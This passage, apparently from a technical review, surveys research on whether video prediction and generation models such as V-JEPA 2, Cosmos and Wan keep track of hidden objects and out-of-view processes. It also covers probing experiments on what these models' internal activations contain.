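Another version of the test leaves the last four frames of the band visible, with the ball in them, so a predictor could fill the gap by connecting the ball's path before and after. The Huge model didn't do this. Its "present" share within the gap stayed between 0 and 18%, about where it had been without the reveal, and the ball's return raised the share only at the step right next to it, from 0 to 15%. Revealing an empty band instead lowered the share at the first step from 92 to 72%. Information seems to reach the hidden region mainly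 from its immediate neighbours.

This could be an effect of the question. V-JEPA 2's training hides the same places in every frame and about 90% of the clip in total, whereas the main test hides one band, only from the split onward, and leaves everything else visible. Xie and Alanwar tried two versions that are closer to training. In the first, a block ahead of the ball is missing from every frame, and the ball rolls into it after a visible approach of 2.1 seconds. The second also removes a random 90% of the remaining context, apart from the ball's approach. These are the "present" shares 0.80 seconds after the ball was last visible:

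| What the encoder receives | Large | Huge | giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Block missing from every frame | 20% | 22% | 23% |
| The same, with 90% of the rest missing too | 23% | 87% | 2% |

In the last row, the Huge model keeps the moving ball until 1.07 seconds, when its score is still 90%, and the score falls to 27% at the next step. The never-shown control scored 70% at the first step and about 2% afterwards, so bias can't explain the result. This model uses the ball's past when few visible neighbours are left to fill in from.

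The exception matters because it occurs under the conditions most like training. The Huge model loses the ball quickly because it has the full picture to work from, not because it is generally unable to keep track of a ball. Training-like conditions make no such difference for the other two sizes, and Xie and Alanwar have no explanation for that. But a robot's camera supplies the full picture, so the main test is arguably closer to how anyone would use such a predictor.

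The pattern fits their suspicion that masking the same places in every frame teaches a predictor to fill in those places from the present frame. It doesn't confirm that suspicion, because predictors they retrained with such masks on rendered scenes did retain information about a moving ball. In *HERA*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026) also suspect that V-JEPA 2's predictor relies too much on recent context. They gave the frozen predictor access to a store of earlier activations, and its accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose from 52.6 to 54.4%. A gain this small, with both scores close to chance, is weak support for any diagnosis.

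### What the encoder has and the predictor leaves out

A predictor can't keep what its input never contained, so Xie and Alanwar also trained linear probes on the encoder. A probe detected the ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when its radius was only 4 pixels. This tests perception, because the ball is in view. The closed box is a stronger test here because its contents are hidden. Using the activations of the tubelets that cover the box, a probe identified what was inside with 91 to 100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds after it closed.

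The encoder processes the whole window at once, so the tubelets of the closed box can draw on the frames in which the ball went in. That isn't memory in the everyday sense either. But those frames and the closed box are also available to the predictor.

The researchers then applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output. In the Huge model, it found the boxed ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none after that. It found an unboxed moving ball in 68% of scenes at the first step, 22% at the second and 8% at the third, compared with 0% in the never-shown control. The gap between encoder and predictor therefore doesn't depend on measuring one with a probe and the other with a distance.

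By contrast, a new probe trained directly on the predictor's output distinguished scenes with a hidden ball from either control with 99 to 100% accuracy at every delay, including in scenes with a box. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the context reaches the output, but that the feature marking a ball as present at this position is missing. The near-perfect score shouldn't count as evidence that the predictor represents the ball as still there. The ball was last seen at the edge of the frame in the exit control and never appeared in the never-shown control, so the probe may be detecting what was visible earlier instead of what the predictor infers about the gap.

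*The JEPA Predictor* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with measures that compare the predictor's output with the encoder's. Nguyen and Nguyen hid the middle of still photographs and had V-JEPA 2's predictor fill in the missing activations. Judged by distance, the filled-in activations looked uninformative, and in pilot tests, classifiers trained on activations from whole pictures did little better than chance on the completed activations. But when 77% of the picture was missing, a new probe trained on the completed activations identified the main object's category, out of nine, with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the encoder alone. The predictor's output evidently has a somewhat different form from the encoder's.

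This difference could lower both the measured distance and the encoder probe's score in the two-worlds test, but it probably doesn't account for the main result. The probe found the moving ball in 68% of outputs at the first step and in none of the controls, so it can detect a ball in predictor output. A fixed difference in form also wouldn't explain why the ball disappears a quarter of a second later, or why removing most of the context brings it back in the Huge model. The size of the remaining trace is less certain, because it depends on how closely the two forms match.

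### A coin in a closed hand

The balls and boxes are simple drawings, so Xie and Alanwar also used first-person videos of real hands. They found moments when a hand opened, closed and opened again, and pasted a coin onto the open palm. While the palm was open, a probe on the encoder's activations for the hand detected the coin with 75 to 89% accuracy. Once the hand had closed, accuracy fell to between 56 and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

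Here the encoder loses the coin, so a predictor that works from its activations can't be expected to recover it. The encoder may lose the coin because the hand's whole appearance changes as it closes, whereas the box keeps its shape and colour while it is closed. Another possible reason is that the pasted coin doesn't move or catch the light quite as a real one would.

A separate test used hands from filmed magic tricks. The coin was in the hand when it closed, had been removed 0.8 seconds earlier, or had never been there. After the hand reopened, the released predictor's output was closer to the version with a coin in 36%, 42% and 33% of cases, respectively. With 39 events at most, these figures are too uncertain to rank.

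### VideoMAE and Cosmos

VideoMAE reconstructs pixels, so the comparison must use pixels too. Its training rescales the pixels in each patch by their own average and spread, so every evenly coloured patch becomes the same blank target. As a result, the first attempt, which used a plain ball, classified scenes that had never contained a ball as "present" 73 to 100% of the time. The never-shown control revealed this error, and switching to a ball with a checked pattern fixed it.

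The Large version of VideoMAE kept the checked ball only at its biggest size, 64 pixels wide, and only for 0.3 seconds. It reconstructed that ball in all scenes at the first step, in 93% at the second and in 13% at the third. The smaller versions kept nothing. Ideal pixel reconstruction favors continuing the ball, just as V-JEPA 2's training target does, because the missing pixels show the ball, so neither training target is enough by itself.

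For Cosmos, in the version with four billion parameters, each video token covers eight frames, or 1.07 seconds at this frame rate. Xie and Alanwar let the model process a clip up to the moment a box opens and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible continuations, one with a ball in the box and one without. Because a ball is harder to predict than an empty box whatever came before, they subtract the same comparison for a control:

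memory = [log p(ball) − log p(no ball)] − [log p(ball) − log p(no ball)] in the control

The result is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. These are the averages over 30 scenes:

| Box | Hidden for | Against a box that never held a ball | Against a ball that left the frame | Scenes above 0 in the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 | 97% |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 | 87% |
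| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 | 53% |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 | 23% |

For the stationary box, +20.7 nats means that the odds of the tokens with the ball were about a billion times higher when the video showed the ball going in than when it showed a ball leaving the frame. That increase is spread over many tokens, and it is much smaller than the +153.4 nats for a ball that stays in view.

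Cosmos gives a ball in the moving box no more probability after a ball went in than in the exit control, where the ball rolled out of the picture. Comparing only with a box that never held a ball would also have suggested success here. But that increase reflects a higher probability of a ball anywhere in the scene, not of one in the box. After 2.13 seconds the difference between the entry and exit conditions is clearly below zero, which Xie and Alanwar can't explain.

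Cosmos thus keeps information about a stationary hidden ball for longer than V-JEPA 2 does, but fails in the same way when a container carries the ball along. It may succeed with a stationary box without maintaining a running state. All the earlier tokens are still in its input, so it could look up the ball's position from just before the box closed, which is still the right place in the picture. This lookup doesn't work when the box moves, because the model has to link the box's new position to what went into it elsewhere. The clips were also smaller than the ones Cosmos was trained on, so comparing its scores between scenes is safer than comparing its absolute scores with another model's.

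### Other readouts of hidden objects

Xie and Alanwar published their test only in October 2026, and no replication seems to have appeared since. The closest thing to independent evidence is *OccJEPA*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They wanted the predictor of V-JEPA 2.1, a later model that Xie and Alanwar didn't test, to complete partly hidden objects. They took scenes made with a game engine, kept only the tubelets that showed the visible part of an object, and let the predictor fill in the rest.

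A hidden part of the object counted as completed if its predicted activation was closer to that of the object's visible part than to that of the background. The released predictor completed 11.4% of the hidden tubelets. After fine-tuning on labelled outlines, it completed 66.5%, while a predictor trained from scratch on the same labels completed 6.6%. The released weights therefore contain useful information about how objects continue where they are hidden, though the predictor makes little use of it without fine-tuning.

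The two studies broadly agree but measure different things. Most of these objects were still partly in view, so the task was closer to completing a shape than to remembering a vanished object. Zhang and colleagues also point out that pretraining teaches the model to predict what is visible in a region, including anything in front, rather than what lies behind it. A low score is therefore partly expected. Because their measure compares predicted activations with the encoder's, the difference in form that Nguyen and Nguyen describe could lower the score further.

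*GEOPHYS* (2026) computes a score from the geometry of a video model's features and compares it with human EEG recordings for a scene in which one object goes behind a screen and two come out. After the second object appears, both the score and the EEG signal are higher than for the possible version of the scene. While everything is behind the screen, the EEG signal stays elevated but the model's score approaches zero. This is consistent with a model that reacts to what emerges without keeping track of what is hidden, although a single score can miss information that a probe would find.

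Models do better when their input is already divided into objects. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) gives small recurrent networks the state of each object instead of pixels. Readouts from the networks' hidden states show strong signs of object permanence during occlusion.

Whether a slot model keeps a hidden object depends on how it updates its slots. In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) built a model that stops updating a slot's appearance when the slot's share of attention drops, so that the background doesn't overwrite a hidden object. In rendered scenes with a fixed camera, where cones cover an object and sometimes carry it off, the object came back to its own slot after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for the slot model they started from. A model like this would be a good positive control for the two-worlds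 test, which so far lacks a system known to keep hidden objects from the start.

The largest gap in the evidence is real video. All the curves for V-JEPA 2's hidden balls come from one renderer, with one row, one speed and rigid boxes, and in the main test the ball is in view for only half a second before it is hidden. *Tracking Through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, 2023) provides annotated real footage of objects that go behind or into other things, and Xie and Alanwar name it as a test they have yet to run. That test would need a second version of each clip with the hidden object removed, as they did with the pasted coin. The loss within 0.3 seconds has so far been shown only in rendered scenes.

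## How training and memory change what persists out of view

Researchers can examine a video generator's output directly. They ask for a scene in which something is happening, have the camera turn away or an object block the view, and check what the video shows afterwards.

A mug on a table should look the same when the camera returns, so a model can predict it correctly by copying the last view. Copying fails for a process that continues out of view, such as a candle burning down, because the model has to estimate how far the process has advanced.

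### Processes that stop when nobody is looking

Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, built 225 tasks around everyday processes such as water filling a glass or a match burning down. Each task gives the model an image and a prompt that starts the process and then interrupts the view, for example with a piece of cardboard or by switching off the light. Models with camera control instead receive a path that turns the camera away and back. A vision-language model first checks that the process started and that the view was blocked. It then judges whether the process progressed while hidden and obeyed physics, and whether the scene stayed coherent.

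| Model | Process moved on | Scene coherent | All three criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | 7.7% | 58.4% | 0.9% |
| Genie 3 (camera control) | 2.9% | 27.3% | 0% |
| GEN3C (camera control) | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |
| HY-WorldPlay (camera control) | 0% | 88.2% | 0% |

HY-WorldPlay has the most coherent scenes and preserves static ones well, but it never continues a process that is out of view.

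The models can generate most of these processes when nothing blocks the view. Across Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process progressed in an average of 84.6% of uninterrupted videos and 17.4% of interrupted ones. For example, an air mattress with an open valve deflated in full view but stopped deflating when the light went out. The automatic judge agreed with people about progress in 80% of cases, while people agreed with each other in 75%. Random labelling errors would make the gap between uninterrupted and interrupted videos look smaller.

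Ma and colleagues suspect that the freezing comes from training data. Models learn camera control partly from rendered scenes in which only the camera moves. When these models do continue a process, they tend to fail to follow the camera instructions. In one video, the camera followed a launching rocket upwards instead of turning right.

### What the camera finds on its return

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench, a larger benchmark with 9,600 videos from 23 models. In a typical case, the camera turns away as a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera comes back. Each of the 25 kinds of scene has four events, which combine moving or staying put with changing state or keeping it.

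The object left the view and returned in a recognisable form in only 2,073 videos. This happened in 3.3% of the videos from Kling v2.6, which receives only a text prompt, because such models usually keep the object in the picture. It happened in 73% of the videos from GEN3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene. A vision-language model then answered yes-or-no questions about the object's state, and it gave the right answers an average probability of 0.64 for GEN3C.

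Lu and colleagues conclude that when an object returns to view, current models show it in the state it was in when last seen. Their scores alone don't establish this. For 14 of the 23 models, the state score is higher after the object returns than while it is in view (0.64 against 0.56 for GEN3C). The two scores cover different sets of videos, so the low scores after a return may partly reflect events that the models can't generate well whether or not the object is hidden. The comparison by Ma and colleagues between interrupted and uninterrupted videos is better evidence that hiding the object causes the errors.

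Scores depended on the type of event. GEN3C scored 0.71 when the object moved to another place and 0.56 when it changed in place, for example by folding. A stored record of surfaces can't contain a change that happened after the recording. Larger models didn't get better state scores. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters in one version of Wan 2.1 raised the share of videos with a usable return from 13.8% to 18.2%, but the state score fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

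Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoBench*, compare ten models with 360 reference clips that show what really happens, 196 of them rendered and 164 filmed. Their reappearance score is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

where n is the number of frames after the return and pᵢ is a detector's confidence that it has found the object in frame i, or 0 if it finds nothing. The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.58. That could mean a confident detection in 58% of the frames or a hesitant one in all of them. An unburnt candle would also count in full, so the score measures whether the object returns, not whether its state is up to date. LTX-Video scored 0.33 largely by hardly moving the camera, so that the object never left the picture.

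Later benchmarks separate the two abilities more explicitly. *SceneMemBench* (2026) includes tests where the camera returns to a scene from a new viewpoint, so a model can't simply copy what it showed before, even if the scene is static. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tested nine models and found that a model can retain what the camera saw well without reliably updating what it missed. Retention also got worse with each further return.

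Two papers raise objections to this line of work. *World Observer* (2026) argues that a vision-language judge can rate whether a reappearance looks natural but can't verify where a moving object should be when it reappears. This applies less to the candle, where the judge needs only the direction of change. *Persistent Computational State* (Lin, 2026) attributes part of the failure to the software that runs the models, which discards their internal state between requests. That may matter for interactive simulators, but it is unlikely to explain failures when the object is hidden and revealed within the same generated clip.

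### Masks that freeze the ball or keep it moving

Researchers can vary training data and objectives more systematically in a predictor than in a commercial generator. Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2 further and repeated their two-worlds test, in which the released predictor usually loses a moving ball within a step or two. A temporally partial mask, unlike V-JEPA's tube masks, hides a block only from a random moment to the end of the clip, so the model's input includes what was there before.

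They first trained only the predictor of the Huge model, for 20,000 steps on 59,000 clips of people and robots handling objects. Half of the masks covered only part of a clip's duration. After this training, the prediction matched a world with the moving ball better than one without it for 1.1 seconds, and did the same for a stationary ball until the end of the clip. But the model had learned to predict that hidden objects stay where they were last seen. When they added a third world, in which the ball stops at that point, 77% of the predictions at 0.8 seconds were closest to that world and only 18% to the one in which the ball rolls on.

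Next, they trained both the encoder and the predictor of the Large model for 16,000 steps. Three runs used only tube masks, and a fourth used a mixture that included temporally partial masks and some synthetic scenes with boxes.

| Further training | Moving ball present, 0.80 s | Stationary ball present, 1.07 s | Closest world for the moving ball at 0.80 s: moving / stopped / gone |
|---|---|---|---|
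| None (released model) | 2% | 12% | 0 / 3 / 97% |
| Tube masks, handling clips, run 1 | 90% | 28% | 45 / 37 / 18% |
| Tube masks, handling clips, run 2 | 82% | 37% | 27 / 57 / 17% |
| Tube masks, internet clips | 90% | 15% | 72 / 17 / 12% |
| Mixed masks | 32% | 100% | 10 / 82 / 8% |

In two of three runs with tube masks, the ball most often kept moving, while with the mixture it froze. Both results look more like learned patterns of what usually happens in a hidden region than a general rule that hidden objects persist, because such a rule would cover both the moving and the stationary ball. The tube-mask models keep the moving ball but usually lose the stationary one, even though its position is easier to predict.

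The cause of the change is unclear, since the released model had also learned from tube masks. The new runs differed from the original training in clip length, the share of the picture hidden and the number of clips, among other things, and Xie and Alanwar haven't isolated the effect of any of these.

On rendered scenes, the kind of mask made little difference. Predictors trained with only tube masks, only temporally partial masks or only causal masks (which hide everything after a certain frame) all kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.3 to 1.6 seconds. In those scenes, an object that rolls into the hidden block always keeps rolling, so training with any of these masks favors the same prediction. None of the predictors learned to keep track of a ball in a box, and at most 18% of their predictions were on the ball's side.

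### Three thousand steps with boxes

Keeping track of objects inside boxes required separate training. Xie and Alanwar rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box, misses it or leaves the picture, and the box later opens. They masked the inside of the box from the moment it opened and trained only the Huge predictor, for 3,000 steps. Before training, the predictor predicted the ball in 5% of scenes when a moving box opened after half a second. After training, it predicted the ball in 100%, even when the box opened after 2.93 seconds. It predicted a ball in none of the scenes where the ball had left the picture or never existed.

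The training and the test used the same renderer, so a perfect score there is not surprising. With backgrounds taken from natural video, the predictor still expected the ball in 85 to 97% of scenes. But it also predicted an unboxed ball in 65 to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap when the last four frames had shown that the ball's path was empty. The predictor trained on natural video with temporally partial masks did respond to this evidence. At 0.8 seconds, it predicted a ball in 5% of scenes when the frames had shown the empty path, compared with 63% when they hadn't. Xie and Alanwar therefore describe the result of the box training as a prior, a fixed expectation that evidence doesn't easily change.

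The box training also raised accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3%. To find out why, the researchers trained three control versions without the box masks. In one, objects moved normally. In another, nothing moved. In the last, every object jumped to a new random position in each frame, so no object could be followed from one frame to the next. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Training scenes | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise over context lengths | Hidden moving ball present, 1.07 s |
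|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Objects move | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

All three controls raised the IntPhys score, but none reliably kept a ball in a closed box (30% at most). With two context frames, training on random jumps gave 4.5 of the 10.1 points gained with normal movement, so nearly half of the gain doesn't require persistent objects. That part may come from adapting to rendered scenes. Training with motionless objects gave almost the full gain, but that predictor usually lost a moving ball, and with the other scoring rule it did no better than the predictor trained on random jumps. A higher IntPhys score alone is therefore not evidence of better object permanence, because several learned behaviors can raise it and the scoring rule affects which ones do.

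The controls also raise doubts about the two-worlds test. The predictor trained on random jumps kept a stationary hidden ball in at least 88% of scenes, although no ball in its training had stayed in place. The background did stay in place, so the predictor may have learned to copy earlier content into the hidden region. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that, on this renderer, their test can't distinguish learned persistence from copying and adaptation to the scenes. On the more realistic IntPhys 2, the box training brought no gain, with scores of 53 to 54% before it and 51 to 54% after.

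A predictor trained on clips of real hands learned that a hand that once held a coin still does. The training clips showed either a coin in a closing hand or no coin at all. The predictor predicted a coin in 75% of the hands that held one when they closed, and in 100% of those from which it had been removed just before. The researchers then added clips of removed coins and scenes with boxes to the training, and trained the encoder as well. In two of these runs, the model separated all three cases perfectly on eight new clips, and nearly as well on four clips of new people. On hands from filmed magic tricks, it predicted a coin in 56% of cases when the coin was there and in about 40% when it had been removed. Although the model had improved at the task it was trained on, its IntPhys accuracy dropped to around 30%, well below chance.

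### A generator trained on 150 kinds of scene

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to a video generator on a much larger scale. They wrote 150 programs that produce animated scenes, 90 about permanence and 60 about solidity. Objects pass through tunnels, disappear behind screens or travel inside containers, while others meet barriers, lose their support or collide. Each program produced 10,000 clips with varying colours, lighting and other details. The model receives the first half of a clip and a text prompt, and must generate the second half, which contains the decisive event.

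They fine-tuned Cosmos3-Nano, a 16-billion-parameter model, on all 1.5 million clips and called the result PWM-WROP. Twenty people compared its videos with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made each video. PWM-WROP came third with an Elo rating of 1,680, behind two commercial models at 1,724. The next-best model that also continues a clip directly from its last frame scored 1,457. On the usual Elo scale, PWM-WROP would win about 78% of comparisons with that model.

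PWM-WROP ranked first for still objects behind a moving screen and third for containers, but only eighth for collisions. In one test, three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one. After half a turn, PWM-WROP's video showed the cup at the back lifting to reveal the ball, while Seedance 2.5's showed the cup now at the front lifting. These scene-type rankings are rough because each uses only about 5 to 14 comparisons per model.

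The size of the gain from training is unknown because the comparison didn't include Cosmos3-Nano before fine-tuning. Many of the competitors also work differently, and some repaint the given clip frame by frame, which makes it hard for them to show what happens next.

A bigger open question is whether the model can handle new kinds of scene. The 300 test clips come from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the model had trained on every kind of scene in the test. The details vary between clips, so it can't simply have memorised them, but it could still have learned 150 separate patterns, such as "the ball is under the cup that started at the front". Training it without any container scenes and then testing it on them would show whether it had learned something more general.

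### Adding a memory

Older systems often had object permanence built in. Xie and Alanwar list several, including ADEPT (2019), which keeps probabilities for each object's state while it is hidden. OPNet (2020) learns to locate an object through full occlusion, and Loci-Looped (2024) carries each object's identity in its own slot. ADEPT's designers supplied the rule that objects persist, so its success can't show that a network would learn this from video.

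HERA, the memory that Yuan and colleagues added to a frozen V-JEPA 2, has only 3 million trainable parameters. It stores activations from the beginning, middle and end of the visible clip, plus an overall summary. A few extra tokens R, called memory registers, read from this store M,

R′ = R + σ(g) × Attention(R, M)

where the learned gate σ(g), a number between 0 and 1, controls how much they take in. The frozen predictor then processes the registers together with its usual input. That input already includes the same part of the clip, so HERA gives the predictor easier access to old information rather than new information.

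The overall gain on IntPhys 2 was less than two points, but the score on fixed-camera videos testing whether objects keep their properties rose from 46.2% to 63.5%. These percentages fit a group of 52 pairs, which would mean nine more correct answers. Yuan and colleagues also chose the best context length for each model and group separately, which makes large differences between small groups more likely. They distinguish this retrieval of evidence from maintaining an object's state.

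WorldMem, a generator for the game Minecraft, stores whole frames. According to *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026), it selects past frames by camera position, overlap with the current view and how recent they are. *Memory Forcing* (2025) describes its training data as 11,000 videos of 1,500 frames each, with frequent changes of viewpoint. This kind of retrieval works well for a house that the player leaves and returns to. If an animal has wandered off, the stored frame shows only where it used to be, so the generator has to predict where it is now.

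A model with a memory may also not use what it retrieves. *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* proposes to test this by replacing the retrieved frames with frames from another place, frames from another video, an average or zeros. If the output is just as good with frames from the wrong place, the model isn't using the specific frames it retrieved.

Ma and colleagues also examined VMem, another model with a memory, but its videos had too many visual faults for a full evaluation. When the camera returned to the first view, VMem reproduced it accurately, but the process shown there had not progressed. They conclude that such a design encourages a model to memorise appearances and reinforces its bias towards static scenes.

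State-space models keep a running state of fixed size instead of a collection of frames. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes video models of this type. In its simplest form, the update is

h(n) = A h(n−1) + B x(n)

where h is the state, x is the new input, and A and B are tables of learned weights. Unlike a stored frame, this state can change while nothing is visible. If h contains a ball's position, 3, and its speed, 2 per frame, and A adds the speed to the position at each step, the position after five hidden frames is 13. But if A also shrinks the state by 1% per frame, only 5% of it is left after 300 frames. The design makes it possible to update a hidden process, but training still has to find suitable weights. Xie and Alanwar haven't applied their two-worlds test to a state-space model or to WorldMem.

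Some generators are designed to continue hidden events explicitly. LiveWorld simulates what happens out of view, and HyDRA was trained on synthetic videos of objects leaving and re-entering the picture. On WRBench, LiveWorld's state score after a return was 0.60 and HyDRA's was 0.45, the lowest of all 23 models. Lu and colleagues report that LiveWorld sometimes brings back two copies of the same subject, while HyDRA reverts to the look of its training scenes, which again suggests that what it learned is tied to those scenes. *World Observer* generates a panorama of the whole surroundings, so events stay in the video when the camera turns away, although a ball in a closed box would still be hidden.

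## What can be read inside video generators

When a camera turns away from a burning candle and back, most video generators show the candle unchanged. Viewers can't tell from the video alone whether the network stopped tracking the burning or had information about it that didn't reach the output. Several studies have therefore probed generators for physical information, but so far they have tested moving objects and impossible events in complete clips, not things out of view.

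### Running the sampler backward

V-JEPA turns a real clip into activations in a single pass. A diffusion model's network takes a partly noisy video and its noise level as input, so a real clip has no single set of activations. Researchers can add random noise to the clip, as in training. But a generator that adds no randomness after the starting noise follows a fixed path from that noise to the finished video, and the noisy clip almost certainly isn't on the path that ends at the original clip.

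In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, the researchers recover this path by running the sampler backward. In a flow-matching model such as Wan2.1, the network outputs a direction v(z, t) from clean video towards noise, where z is the compressed video and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). One generation step of size Δ is

z(t − Δ) = z(t) − Δ v(z(t), t)

Reversing the step exactly would require the direction at the noisier point, which is still unknown. The researchers use the direction at the known point instead:

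z(t + Δ) ≈ z(t) + Δ v(z(t), t)

Suppose z is a single number, and a step with Δ = 0.1 starts at 2.00, where the direction is 3.0. The step ends at 2.00 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.70. If the direction at 1.70 is 2.8, the backward step returns to 1.70 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.98, an error of 0.02. Halving Δ cuts the error of each step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total error roughly halves.

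With 100 backward steps, the recovered noise regenerated the original clip with only minor faults. With 20 steps, the clip looked much the same, but a probe's accuracy on Wan's activations fell from 82% to 57%. The researchers conclude that the physical information depends on following the exact path. Another possibility is that coarse backward steps produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data. Clips with random noise added also lie off the path, but the network was trained on such clips, and other researchers have read motion from them almost perfectly.

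### Possible and impossible clips

The study covers three fairly small generators, Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters and CogVideoX and LTX-Video with 2 billion each. The researchers gave each generator video halfway between noise and clean, averaged each layer's activations over all positions, and trained a linear probe on the averages to label single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel as possible or impossible. All three generators scored higher than the four encoders tested, two versions each of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. Accuracy, averaged over layers and categories, was 81.27% for Wan2.1 and 71.36% for the Large version of V-JEPA 2. The same kind of probe scored 50%, which is chance, on the compressed video before the generator had processed it.

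This comparison uses accuracy averaged over layers, which weak early layers pull down. Joseph and colleagues found V-JEPA 2 near chance in its early layers on IntPhys. An encoder that scored 50% in the first third of its layers and 82% in the rest would average 71%. Wan's higher average may therefore mean that the information is readable in more of its layers, not that its best layer contains more of it than V-JEPA 2's best layer. Wan's best layer reached 88.9%, within the 85 to 95% that Joseph and colleagues measured on IntPhys in the layers of V-JEPA 2 after accuracy rose.

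The first layers were the weakest in the generators too. The best layers were 22 of 30 in Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX-Video. The best layer scored above 76% at every noise level except fully clean video. On the harder IntPhys 2, both generators and encoders scored between about 55% and 68%.

To find out which layers affect the generated video, the researchers added noise to one layer at a time:

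h′ = h + 0.5 s ε

where s is the standard deviation of the numbers in activation h, and ε is random noise. They regenerated possible scenes with this disturbance, ran the new videos backward and let the probes judge them. In Wan, disturbing the first nine layers did the most damage, with a peak around layers 3 to 5. CogVideoX was most sensitive in its first few layers, and LTX-Video in both early and late ones.

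The layers that are easiest to read are therefore not the ones where noise does the most harm. But noise in an early layer passes through every later one and may spoil the whole picture, and the experiment doesn't measure this general damage separately. It shows where the generator is sensitive to noise, which is weak evidence about where it handles physics.

### The case for hidden knowledge

The study's subtitle suggests that video diffusion models "know more than they show". According to the study, possible and impossible events can be told apart from the network's activations but not from its compressed input, so the network must construct this information itself. Since generators still produce impossible videos, some of the information must fail to reach the output.

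The probes label benchmark clips that researchers gave to the network, while the failures occur in videos the network generates itself. This weakens the evidence, because a network might recognise a finished clip as impossible without having represented the correct event while generating its own. A fairer test would compare the activations and the output for the same video at the same moment.

Such an output exists at every step, because the predicted direction also gives a running estimate of the clean video:

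ẑ₀ = z(t) − t v(z(t), t)

Ghorbani points out that the network computes this estimate from its activations and the noisy input, so the estimate can't contain information that is in neither. The activations might contain information that the estimate lacks. But a trained probe on a layer may outperform a crude measurement of the estimate only because the layer is easier to read. Showing that the layer contains information missing from the estimate requires getting better predictions from the two together than from an equally careful readout of the estimate alone.

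### Balance, flight and the fall of a jump

Ghorbani made this comparison with generators of human movement. These models output joint positions, so the physics of every estimate can be calculated exactly. Ghorbani used two versions of MDM, one with 50 denoising steps and one with 1,000, and MotionDiffuse, which has a different design.

Conditional probing had found no gain from the layer for balance in the 50-step MDM. Flight, when neither foot touches the ground, also looked like hidden knowledge at first. A linear probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the height and movement of the feet in the estimate. Ghorbani then tuned the readouts from the estimate and the layer in the same way, choosing between linear probes and small neural networks.

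A third property was the fall rate of jumps. It comes from fitting a parabola to the height of the body's centre of mass,

height = a₀ + a₁τ + a₂τ²

where τ is time in seconds. The fall rate is −2a₂, which is 9.81 metres per second squared for a real jump. These are the scores for predicting the finished movement a fifth of the way through generation (AUROC for flight, R² for the others):

| Property and model | Estimate | Layer | Both | Gain from the layer |
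|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, MDM (1,000 steps) | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 | −0.002 |
| Balance, MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0 |
| Flight, MDM (50 steps) | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.983 | −0.001 |
| Flight, MotionDiffuse | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.000 |
| Fall rate, MDM (50 steps) | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | +0.077 |
| Fall rate, MDM (1,000 steps) | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 | +0.076 |
| Fall rate, MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 | +0.025 |

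The layers' apparent advantage disappears for balance and flight but remains for the fall rate. In the 50-step MDM, the 95% interval for the fall-rate gain is 0.051 to 0.107, and also giving the readout the text prompt didn't explain the gain. For MotionDiffuse, the gain disappeared in one of two repeat fits.

The gain also fades during generation. In both versions of MDM it shrank to 0.043 by 40% of the way through, and by 60% no layer added more than 0.02. It has to be zero by the end, because the estimate then determines the finished movement. MDM's layers hold some information about a jump before it appears in the estimate. But the probes predict how fast the generated body will fall, whether or not that rate is physically correct, so the result doesn't show that the model encodes the right rate and generates a wrong one.

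### What Wan's compressed input contains

Ghorbani's probes on Wan2.1's compressed video also test the claim that this input contains no information about plausibility. A linear probe on the input's average over time and space had close to chance accuracy, but the size of the frame-to-frame change in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid was enough to pick the possible clip in 77.9% of IntPhys pairs.

The absolute change works better than the signed change because an impossible event can either raise or lower a feature. Suppose a feature is 1 where a ball is visible and 0 where it isn't. A vanishing ball changes it by −1 and a ball that appears from nowhere changes it by +1, so no single weight on the signed change scores both events higher than no change. The absolute change is 1 in both cases. Location matters too, since absolute changes averaged over the whole frame, together with the averaged features,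 reached only 57.4%.

This shows that a probe can score at chance even when its input contains the information. The generator makes that information much easier to read, although nobody trained it to do so. On single clips, Ghorbani's best readout of the compressed video scored 62.1%, far below the 81.27% for Wan's activations, though the Wan figure also includes InfLevel. The generator does not "construct" the information in the strong sense of creating it, because running the sampler backward without randomness adds no information about the clip.

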